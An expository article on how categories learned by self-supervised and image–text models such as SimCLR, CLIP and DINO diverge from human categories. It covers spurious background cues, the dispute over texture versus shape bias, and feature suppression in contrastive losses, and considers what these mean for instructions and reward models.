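# How the categories of self-supervised models differ from human ones, and what that does to instructions and reward models

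## Self-supervised learning, categories and specification

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on targets made from the data itself, such as a hidden patch of a photograph, the next word of a sentence or a second view of the same image, so people don't need to label the data. The network learns a representation, which turns each input into a long vector of numbers, and the closeness of two vectors serves as a measure of similarity. A learned category is a set of inputs that the model treats alike. It can correspond to a cluster of vectors, a direction in the vector space or the region on one side of a boundary. Some learned categories match the ones people use, but others match them only on the examples that someone happened to check.

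The mismatch starts to matter when people tell a system what they want. A specification is any way of doing this, such as an instruction, a handful of examples, comparisons between answers or a reward function. People write specifications using their own categories, but the system carries them out using the categories it learned. Category divergence is the difference between a learned category and the human category it stands in for.

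### Four training objectives

Contrastive learning works on pairs of views. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), the training program makes two views of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting the colours and blurring it a little. A network called the encoder turns each view into a vector. In a batch of $N$ photographs, training pulls the two vectors from the same photograph together and pushes each away from the $2(N-1)$ vectors from the other photographs. It pushes two photographs of different cows apart just as it does a cow and a truck. If the vectors for cows still end up near one another, it is because the encoder picks up on things their photographs share, which may include the grass.

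CLIP, introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), replaces the second view with a caption. Its developers collected 400 million image–text pairs from the web and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to place each image close to its own caption and far from the other captions in a batch of 32,768. Some researchers call this "weakly supervised" rather than self-supervised, though the choice is partly a matter of taste. Captions are full of human category words, so CLIP gets a good deal of information about human categories that SimCLR does not, even though no annotator sorts the images into a fixed list of classes. SigLIP 2, a widely used newer relative, combines image–text matching with captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction, according to the model descriptions in *Revisiting Model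 Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *RADIO1D* (2026) lists PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL among the vision-language models that use SigLIP 2 to process images.

Self-distillation drops the negative examples. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original DINO, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. The teacher gets only large crops of an image and the student also gets small ones, so the student has to match, from a small part of the image, what the teacher outputs from most of it. Masked prediction instead hides part of the input. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that learns to fill in the missing pixels after 75% of an image's patches are removed.

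*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 6.7 billion parameters trained with self-distillation and a patch-level prediction task. The training objective uses no labels, but the choice of images still reflects human categories. The team selected some of the training data from about 17 billion Instagram images by its similarity to existing research datasets. A tenth of training used batches drawn only from ImageNet-1k, which people had assembled around a thousand named classes.

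Language models learn by next-word prediction. As *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets it out, the network turns the text so far into a hidden representation $\mathbf{h}$, a matrix $\mathbf{U}$ turns $\mathbf{h}$ into one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text so far}) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}).$$

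Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next (strictly, the token, which may be only part of a word). Kaiming He and colleagues point out a difference between text and images that is relevant to categories. People use words to convey meaning, so predicting a missing word requires some understanding of meaning, whereas neighbouring pixels are often enough to fill in a missing patch of an image. For this reason, the researchers hide much of each image during training.

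### Attaching a human category

None of these objectives contains the category "cow". Someone has to attach it afterwards, and this is where specification meets the learned categories.

The simplest way to attach human categories to a trained network is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, compute its representations of some labelled photographs, and fit a classifier that checks whether a weighted sum of the numbers in each representation passes a threshold. This draws one flat boundary through the existing representation space. Fine-tuning also uses labelled examples, but it adjusts the network itself, so the space can change shape. In the default setup of He and colleagues, a linear probe on the masked autoencoder reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while fine-tuning the same model reached 84.9%. A poor probe result therefore doesn't show that the network has failed to pick up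 a category, because it may represent the category in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

Probes also have a bias of their own. Many different boundaries may separate the cows from everything else in the training photographs, and standard fitting methods tend towards the one with the smallest weights. Along a direction in which the representations vary a lot, a small weight already moves the score a long way, which makes that direction cheap to use. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the total cost as

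$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is how heavily the probe relies on that direction once all directions have the same scale. A direction with 25 times the variance costs a twenty-fifth as much. So if background varies more than animal shape does, a probe fitted to cow labels will lean towards background, even where shape would have separated the training photographs too.

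They illustrated this with simulated data in which an irrelevant feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the relevant one. Ordinary logistic regression relied on the irrelevant feature. Whitening the data first, which means rescaling every direction to equal variance, brought accuracy on new data close to perfect as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than training samples.

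With CLIP, a user can write text prompts instead of using labelled photographs. The text encoder turns a prompt for each candidate class, such as "A photo of a cow.", into a vector, and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose vector is closest to the image's own. Radford and colleagues note that this also amounts to a linear classifier, with weights computed from words instead of fitted to examples. The wording of the prompt matters quite a lot. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone can't distinguish them. Using the sentence template instead of the class name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

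An example can leave it unclear which category it is meant to illustrate. A single photograph of a cow also shows grass, daylight and a fence, and it could equally be an example of any of them. Radford and colleagues suggest that this is probably why a CLIP prompt with no examples did about as well as a probe fitted to four examples per class.

For judgments like "helpful" or "polite", developers usually train a reward model to score outputs as a person would. They then use the scores to train or select a policy, the model that chooses the outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common design, in which a small linear layer (the reward head) turns a language model's final representation into a single number. The training data are typically pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the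 field, calls the resulting score a proxy for human judgment. Some newer reward models reason in text before giving a verdict. In *RLBFF* (2025), the model works through a stated principle and answers yes or no, and the reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The linear head can fail in the same way as a probe, because it computes its score from a representation that formed mostly before the model was trained on judgments of helpfulness.

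### Three forms of divergence

A learned category can differ from a human one in its members, in its graded structure, or in the cues that decide membership.

The simplest difference is in membership, where the model includes things that people leave out of a category, or leaves out things that people include. For example, the prompt "crane" might return both birds and construction machinery. People tend to notice this kind of difference quickly because they can see it in the results.

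Human categories have graded structure, in that people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A model could agree with people about which animals are birds and still rank their typicality differently. The nearest evidence concerns similarity between kinds of object, which is related to typicality but distinct from it. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. They aligned the human similarity structure with each model's using only the distances between objects, without their names, and counted how many objects were matched to themselves. The best CLIP models matched about 20%. Models trained on images alone stayed at chance, reaching at most 1.46%, although the contrastive ones still formed broad clusters,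 such as animals and vehicles, about as well as supervised models did. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances was around 0.4 for both supervised and contrastive models and did not show the difference in matching. The 27 models tested included no DINO model, so the result may not hold for the current generation.

A difference in deciding cues is the hardest kind of mismatch to notice, because on familiar data the model's categories and the human ones have the same members. A cue here is any measurable property of an input that can settle how a model groups it, such as an outline, a texture, a background or a caption burned into the corner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a medical case. The researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using representations from PubMedCLIP, a version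 of CLIP adapted to radiology images. Accuracy, averaged over positive and negative scans, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on scans from one of the two sources, where 40% of the COVID-negative scans were classified as positive. The model correctly represented pairs of positive scans as similar, but when the researchers traced that similarity back to regions of the images, it came from text-like annotations on both scans and had little to do with the lungs.

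### The cow on the beach

Suppose, as an idealised example, that people call a photograph "cow" when there is a cow in it, but the model's category is "large animal on grass". Of 100 test photographs, 97 contain either both a cow and grass or neither. The two rules agree on all 97, because both apply to a cow on grass and neither applies when there is no cow and no grass. The other three show a cow on a road, a horse in a meadow and an empty lawn. The model gets the first two wrong and the lawn right, since there is no animal on it. Agreement is therefore 98%, and it would be at least 97% whatever those three photographs showed.

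Most developers would take that as a sign that the model has learned what a cow is. Now test it on 100 photographs of cows on beaches. The model answers no every time and agreement is zero, although nothing about the model has changed. Write $h(x)$ for the human answer on photograph $x$, $m(x)$ for the model's, and $D$ for the distribution the photographs come from. Then

$$\text{agreement}_D = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[m(x) = h(x)\right].$$

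Computing the two rules' agreement requires choosing a $D$. They differ on cows off grass and on other large animals on grass, so their agreement is one minus the share of such photographs in $D$.

Real models use several cues at once, so they usually degrade instead of failing outright. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), the source of the cow example, showed that a commercial tagging service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but gave a cow on a beach tags such as "water" and "seashore". Those few pictures are anecdotal, but the paper also measured the effect using wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot. A classifier made errors on 19% of images from camera sites it had trained on and 41% from new sites in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more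 than twice as high. The scenery outside the crop therefore can't be the whole explanation. Lighting and the background left inside the crop may account for some of the rest.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using a dataset called Waterbirds that they built by pasting photographs of birds onto water and land backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network fine-tuned in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled least well. Accuracy on a model's worst subgroup is called worst-group accuracy.

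Both of those experiments trained their classifiers on human labels, so the training photographs could have taught the link between animal and scenery. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) removed that possibility in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* by testing models on Waterbirds with text prompts alone. CLIP scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group, and SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Guessing between the two classes would score 50%. The averages are also low, so background is probably not the only problem, but it is hard to explain a gap of more than 20 points between the average and the worst group without it. They also found that CLIP's vector for a composite scene is close to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background, and that SigLIP 2's is even closer, so the background stays in the representation, where a prompt or a probe can pick it up.

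One advantage of worst-group accuracy over average accuracy is that it doesn't change with the proportions of the groups. But someone has to name the groups and collect photographs for each, which for the cow model would have meant thinking to include beaches.

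## Texture and shape: the best-known difference and the dispute about it

Testers can separate a cow from the grass behind it by photographing the cow somewhere else, but separating an animal's shape from its surface texture is harder. In ordinary photographs, an elephant's skin and outline almost always appear together, so a network could recognize elephants well using either one. Researchers have to alter the images to find out which it uses.

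### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The source images were 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly, so if a network labeled the cat-shaped image "elephant", it wasn't because it couldn't recognize the original cat.

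The researchers combined the pictures into 1,280 images and left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. They then counted the answers that matched the shape, $n_{\text{shape}}$, and the answers that matched the texture, $n_{\text{texture}}$:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Answers that match neither cue drop out of the formula.

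Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second and clicked one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture, and their shape bias was 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (a type that applies the same small filters across an image), scored 22.1%. VGG-16 scored 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. All four networks had learned from ImageNet's human labels, so the original result doesn't by itself show anything about self-supervised models.

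Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks favour texture because it is often enough to identify an object. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. To make texture useless, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias was 81%, which shows that the architecture doesn't force a network to favour texture. However, it classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

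### Three objections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the design of the test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

They object first that the texture pictures also contained local shapes, meaning the contours of an object's parts. This was partly because Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of identical man-made objects as a texture, so the "bottle texture" was a picture full of bottles. A network that answers "bottle" to such an image may well be recognising bottles by their shape.

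Style transfer also spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all positions, so the texture could contribute from more places. For one control in the 2018 experiments, the researchers filled an object's silhouette with the texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. The researchers considered the images hard to interpret, but one would expect a weaker bias if the textured background had been adding to the effect.

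The last objection is that the answer screen may have nudged people towards shape, because the icons they clicked on showed the outlines of objects. Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore shape and report the texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. That suggests a strong habit, but they answered on the same kind of screen, so we can't tell from this control how much the icons contributed.

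### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose a different test, called cue suppression. It starts with an ordinary photograph, weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy falls. They use six transformations, two for each cue:

- For shape, they cut the image into a grid of squares and either shuffle the squares or rotate each one in place.
- For texture, they apply a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, or an ordinary Gaussian blur.
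- For colour, they convert the image to greyscale or swap its red, green and blue channels at random.

The comparison with people used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Shuffling a 3×3 grid disrupted overall shape, shuffling a 6×6 grid disrupted local shape, the bilateral filter reduced texture, and greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took part, and this time the answer screen showed words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

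| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer, supervised | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
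| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when the filter smooths away texture, but only 28% when the shuffle breaks up local shape. With the shuffle, people keep 76% and ConvNeXtV2 keeps 65%. Training the same ResNet-50 architecture with a modern recipe, which has stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, raises its score from 28% to 62%. CLIP stays within about three percentage points of people in every column.

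The table's rows can't be read as a ranking of cues, because the transformations differ in strength. The researchers measured images transformed with nearly the same settings and found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose little accuracy after filtering because much of the texture was still there. The shuffling result is better evidence against the texture hypothesis. Every square keeps its texture when it moves, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should do nearly as well as before, but the standard ResNet-50 doesn't.

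Comparing people with a network in the same column is safer because both were tested on the same images, but two details affect the size of the gap. The first is that shuffling creates a grid of artificial edges. When Burgert and colleagues drew such a grid over intact photographs, the standard ResNet-50 fell to 81% with a 4×4 grid and 54% with an 8×8 grid. Shuffling lowered it to 55% and 7%, so the grid lines account for some of the drop but not most of it. The second is the scoring rule, which counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above one half. Accepting the network's top answer instead raises the standard ResNet-50 from 28% to 36% under local shuffling, and ConvNeXtV2 from 65% to 75%, which is almost the human figure.

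The features a network relies on also vary with the subject matter. ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite images lost a lot of accuracy when the filter smoothed the images, and most of those trained on medical images lost a lot without colour. This may not be a divergence from human categories, because people may also recognise farmland and residential areas by texture, and the study tested people only on everyday objects.

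### Preference and reliance

The 2018 and 2025 results can both be right because they measure different things. Cue-conflict images measure preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues conflict, while suppression measures reliance, which is how much accuracy the network loses when a cue is suppressed in images where the cues normally agree.

Suppose a network adds up points for each class and outputs the class with the highest total. In an ordinary photograph, the right class gets 3 points from texture and 2 from shape, while the strongest wrong class gets 1, so the network answers correctly by 5 points to 1. In a conflict image, the texture's class gets 3 points and the shape's class gets 2, so the network chooses the texture's class every time and its shape bias is 0%. If the texture is removed from the ordinary photograph, the right class still wins by 2 points to 1. The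 network therefore loses no accuracy without texture, even though it chooses texture over shape in every conflict image.

Conversely, a network can have a shape bias of 100% and still depend on texture. Suppose another network gives a class 2 points for shape and 1 for texture, and some wrong class gets 2.5 points on half of all images and none on the rest. The network classifies every ordinary photograph correctly, because the right class gets 3 points. On half of the conflict images the wrong class scores highest, but the shape-bias formula excludes those answers. On the other half the shape class scores highest, so the shape bias is 100%. If texture is removed, the network misclassifies half of the ordinary photographs, because the right class gets only 2 points.

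This example depends on the formula leaving out answers that match neither cue, and real scores have the same weakness. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network with 8% of answers matching shape and 2% matching texture has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. They also gradually lowered the numerical precision of ResNet networks from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate, but their shape preference on the cue-conflict test rose, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a network's vision is more like a human's.

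The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. Kim and colleagues found that when convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could choose any label for the 2018 images, they named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21% of the time. When the networks were limited to a preselected set of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting those averages into the formula gives the same networks a shape bias of about 16% with any label allowed and 40% with the preselected set.

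People also have trouble with the images. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify shapes and textures, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the 2018 images, kappa was only 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes. So people may choose shape partly because they can't tell what the texture is meant to be. That probably inflates the human score of 96%, though it is hard to know by how much.

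Their replacement test uses separate images for each cue. Ten categories, such as hourglass, appear as clean shapes, and ten others, such as brain coral, appear as textures. The score depends on how high the right label comes in the network's full ranking. If the right label has rank $r_i$ for image $i$, then sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

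and texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.77 on the 2018 images and 0.49 on the new ones, so it has practically no preference.

However, "preference" has a rather different meaning here. No image in the new test pits shape against texture, and the test uses different categories for the two. It measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which cue the network would follow if they conflicted. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from various training methods, and those expectations could be wrong.

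### How self-supervised and image–text models score

CLIP is more shape-biased than the networks of 2018, but still much less so than people when shape and texture conflict. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of about 60% in a large CLIP vision transformer. They also tested vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions in text. When these models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. It was similar when they wrote captions, apart from an outlier at 38%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may well be out of date for current systems.

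A prompt can change which cue a model relies on. Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the question, with little effect on accuracy, though no prompt brought a model near the human score. They generally found it easier to steer models towards texture than towards shape, whereas people instructed to report texture found it very hard. The same image encoder can therefore supply both cues, and the language model and the prompt help determine which one affects the answer.

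For models trained on images alone, the measured shape preference depends on the test. Kim and colleagues compared three self-supervised ResNet-50 networks with a label-trained baseline. The self-supervised networks' shape preference did not differ significantly from the baseline's on the 2018 images, but it was clearly higher on the new images. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three networks. Kim and colleagues also tested DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Every version tested had a significant shape preference on the new images. On the 2018 images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models did.

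A model that recognises clean shapes, or prefers them, may still not take in the arrangement of a whole object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it names both correctly. Since the pieces are identical, local texture can't distinguish the two pictures, and making a model less sensitive to texture can't raise its score. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 81.

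Among 86 models, DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP (another image–text model) scored highest, and the best approached human performance. A SigLIP vision transformer got 77.8% of pairs right, compared with 23.6% for a supervised one of the same size, although their ImageNet accuracies were within two points of each other. When Doshi and colleagues let each image patch in DINOv2's middle layers exchange information only with its close neighbours, the score fell sharply. Restricting patches to distant ones instead made little difference. This suggests that the model combines information from distant parts of the object. Across all models, the correlation between this score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

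CLIP's texture bias changes during training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved versions of an OpenCLIP model over 65 passes through its training data. Texture bias was strongest in the early passes and then declined, bringing the model closer to people in how it classified conflict images, while its classification accuracy kept rising. At each stage they also measured whether the similarity the model assigned to a picture and a distorted copy tracked people's ratings of image quality. This match with human ratings also peaked early and then declined.

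Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that one underlying process drives these changes, and report a correlation of 0.85 between texture bias and agreement with the quality ratings. But quantities that drift during training tend to correlate even without a shared cause, and the study followed only one model. The order in which the changes occur is more informative than the correlation. Stopping training early, or training a small model briefly, could leave more texture bias than one would expect from the published scores of finished models.

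### Training changes that raise shape bias

The largest increase comes from imitating how children's eyesight develops. Newborns have blurred vision with little contrast or colour, and sharpness, contrast and colour all improve gradually. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and used them to alter training photographs. The network starts training on heavily degraded images, which become sharper and more colourful as its simulated age increases. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the program separates each image into coarse and fine spatial patterns, deletes those weaker than a threshold, and lowers the threshold with age.

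On a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Lu and colleagues trained three versions on their "developmental visual diet", with different settings:

- The version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 0.90. Adults score about 0.96 and children aged four to six about 0.88.
- The balanced version reached 0.83 and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy.
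- The version tuned for accuracy reached 0.70 and gained 2 points, ending at 65.0%.

Networks can therefore become substantially more shape-biased without losing accuracy, but those that came close to human levels of shape bias did lose accuracy. These networks learned from labels, but the balanced settings also increased shape bias in two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and BYOL.

Contrast mattered more than blur. Simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone. Presenting the same degradations in random order instead of by age led the network to make fewer choices based on shape.

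Language can push in the same direction. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, added a frozen language model to the training of image classifiers in two ways. In the explicit version, the language model turns a description of each class into a vector, and training penalises differences between the similarities among images and the similarities among their class descriptions:

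$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\left\lVert S_{\text{image}} - S_{\text{language}}\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $S_{\text{image}}$ and $S_{\text{language}}$ are tables of pairwise similarities for a batch of $N$ images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the implicit version, image features pass through a frozen part of the language model before reaching the classifier.

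Explicit and implicit guidance both moved choices on conflict images towards shape. Explicit guidance also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 58.7% to 65.6%. Implicit guidance raised TinyImageNet accuracy slightly, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes, from 77.0% to 74.1%. The networks were mostly small and trained on small datasets. Still, the result fits with the higher scores of CLIP, which learns from captions.

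In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) trained networks on line drawings before photographs. They report a stronger shape bias, and accuracy on a ten-class photograph dataset rose from 68.8% to 73.6%. The gain on ImageNet was about one percentage point.

A higher shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network perceives shape better. Doshi and colleagues found that training on repainted images or adversarial images (pictures with small changes designed to cause errors) greatly raised shape bias but barely improved anagram scores. Lu and colleagues found something similar with scenes whose parts together form a large hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of images, and one trained on repainted images did so in 14.3%. Their own shape-tuned network reached 36.2%, ahead of the general-purpose models GPT-4o (15.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%), which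 newer models have since replaced. So the developmental training seems to change more than the cue-conflict score. But 36% is still low for a task that people find easy, and a shape bias of 0.90 alone would make the gap look nearly closed.

### Which differences hold up

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels do differ from people in preference. When style transfer sets shape against texture, the networks mostly choose texture, while people mostly choose shape. The gap of more than 50 points between people and every one of the 2018 networks is probably too large, because the backgrounds were textured and people couldn't identify some of the textures, but these flaws seem unlikely to explain all of it. The popular summary that such networks recognise objects by texture goes too far, because shuffling the pieces of a photograph would then do much less harm. Suppression tests show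 a second difference, that older convolutional networks depend much more than people do on intact local structure. Better training removes a good part of this difference.

CLIP, by contrast, is nearly indistinguishable from people when one cue is weakened, but scores about 36 points below them when two cues conflict. The two figures come from CLIP models of different sizes, but size is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The difference is in which cue decides the category, so ordinary test photographs don't reveal it. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 can clearly use the shape of a whole object, but that doesn't show which cue they follow when cues conflict. A user who asks any of these models for pictures of cats will usually get cats. The risk is in images where an object's surface and outline suggest different categories, such as a knitted toy, a bronze statue or a cat in an elephant costume.

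## Shortcut features in self-supervised training

A shortcut feature is a cue that is enough to do well in training but doesn't define the category people mean. In supervised training, the labels at least penalise a shortcut on every training image where it gives the wrong answer. Self-supervised training has no such check, because any cue that helps with the training task lowers the loss. If the task is to match two views of a photograph of a cow on grass, the grass may work as well as the cow.

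### How the wrong cue can satisfy the loss

A contrastive encoder has to pick out the second view of a photograph from $N$ candidates, of which $N-1$ come from other photographs. Most contrastive methods score the match with some version of the InfoNCE loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between two vectors, $x^+$ is the right candidate and the $x_i^-$ are the wrong ones. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right candidate, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

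Now suppose that an encoder's vectors depend on a single cue, which has $K$ equally likely values and is the same in both views. Images with the same value get the same vector, and images with different values get vectors so far apart that they add almost nothing to the sum. About $(N-1)/K$ of the wrong candidates share the right candidate's value, and the encoder can't tell them apart from it. The probability of the right candidate is then about $1/(1+(N-1)/K)$, which gives

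$$\mathcal{L} \approx \log\left(1+\frac{N-1}{K}\right).$$

For a batch of 256, the loss comes out as follows:

| Number of values the cue can take | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same as guessing) | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 (almost unique to each image) | 0.0003 |

An encoder that uses only a cue with ten possible values can still lower its loss a lot by learning other features of the image. If the cue is almost unique to each image, the loss is already close to zero, so training does little to make the encoder learn those other features.

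The mix of colours in a photograph is a shortcut feature, because two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours. SimCLR therefore distorts the colours of each crop. Without this step, its representations are much worse at separating kinds of object.

### Feature suppression

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested what happens when augmentation leaves an easy cue intact. They attached a random number to each image as extra channels, identical in both views. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the representation no better than that of a model that ignores the photograph. Fifteen bits give 32,768 possible values, so the formula above gives a loss of about 0.03 for a batch of 1,024.

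Larger batches don't solve this. Each extra bit doubles $K$, so the batch must also double to keep the loss the same. A 30-bit cue would need a batch of more than a billion images.

The theory of feature suppression comes mainly from *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021), which describes each image by several independent features, such as colour, shape and texture. An encoder suppresses a feature if the vectors it produces have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. It distinguishes the feature if it always maps images with different values to separate regions of the vector space.

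"Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?" proves that, for any given feature, an encoder that suppresses it and an encoder that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible contrastive loss. The proof assumes infinitely many negative examples and independent features whose values spread evenly over a sphere. Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest when two views of the same image get the same vector and the vectors of different images spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs only one evenly spread feature meets both conditions, so reaching the minimum doesn't show which features an encoder has learned. The theorem doesn't predict which of these encoders training will find, and the features of real photographs are rarely independent.

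Robinson and colleagues trained encoders on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images in which colour, shape and texture each take ten values. Across 33 encoders, those with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. The loss formula doesn't predict this, because an encoder that uses only colour could still lower its loss a lot by learning shape. In a batch of 256, using colour alone would give a loss of 3.3, and using all three features would give 0.2.

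Suppression probably also depends on how easy a cue is to learn and how much room the representation has. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) reports that giving an irrelevant cue more random bits made suppression worse, while a longer representation vector reduced it.

An obvious remedy is to use harder negatives, which are wrong candidates that closely resemble the right one. If every candidate is red, the encoder can't use colour to choose between them and has to use shape or texture. But colour then disappears from the representation, because the vectors for the red images have to spread over the whole sphere, as do those for the blue images, and the two groups overlap. Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder with the lowest loss on such batches suppresses whatever the candidates have in common. In their experiments, easy negatives gave good accuracy on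 colour and poor accuracy on shape and texture, and hard negatives reversed this.

Their own remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the task harder without specifying any feature in advance. It subtracts a small amount from the similarity of the right pair, adds the same amount to the similarity of every wrong pair, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. An encoder that only just separates the candidates using its current features can then reduce its loss by learning more features. On Trifeature, this improved the encoder's representation of all three features at once. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 81.1%.

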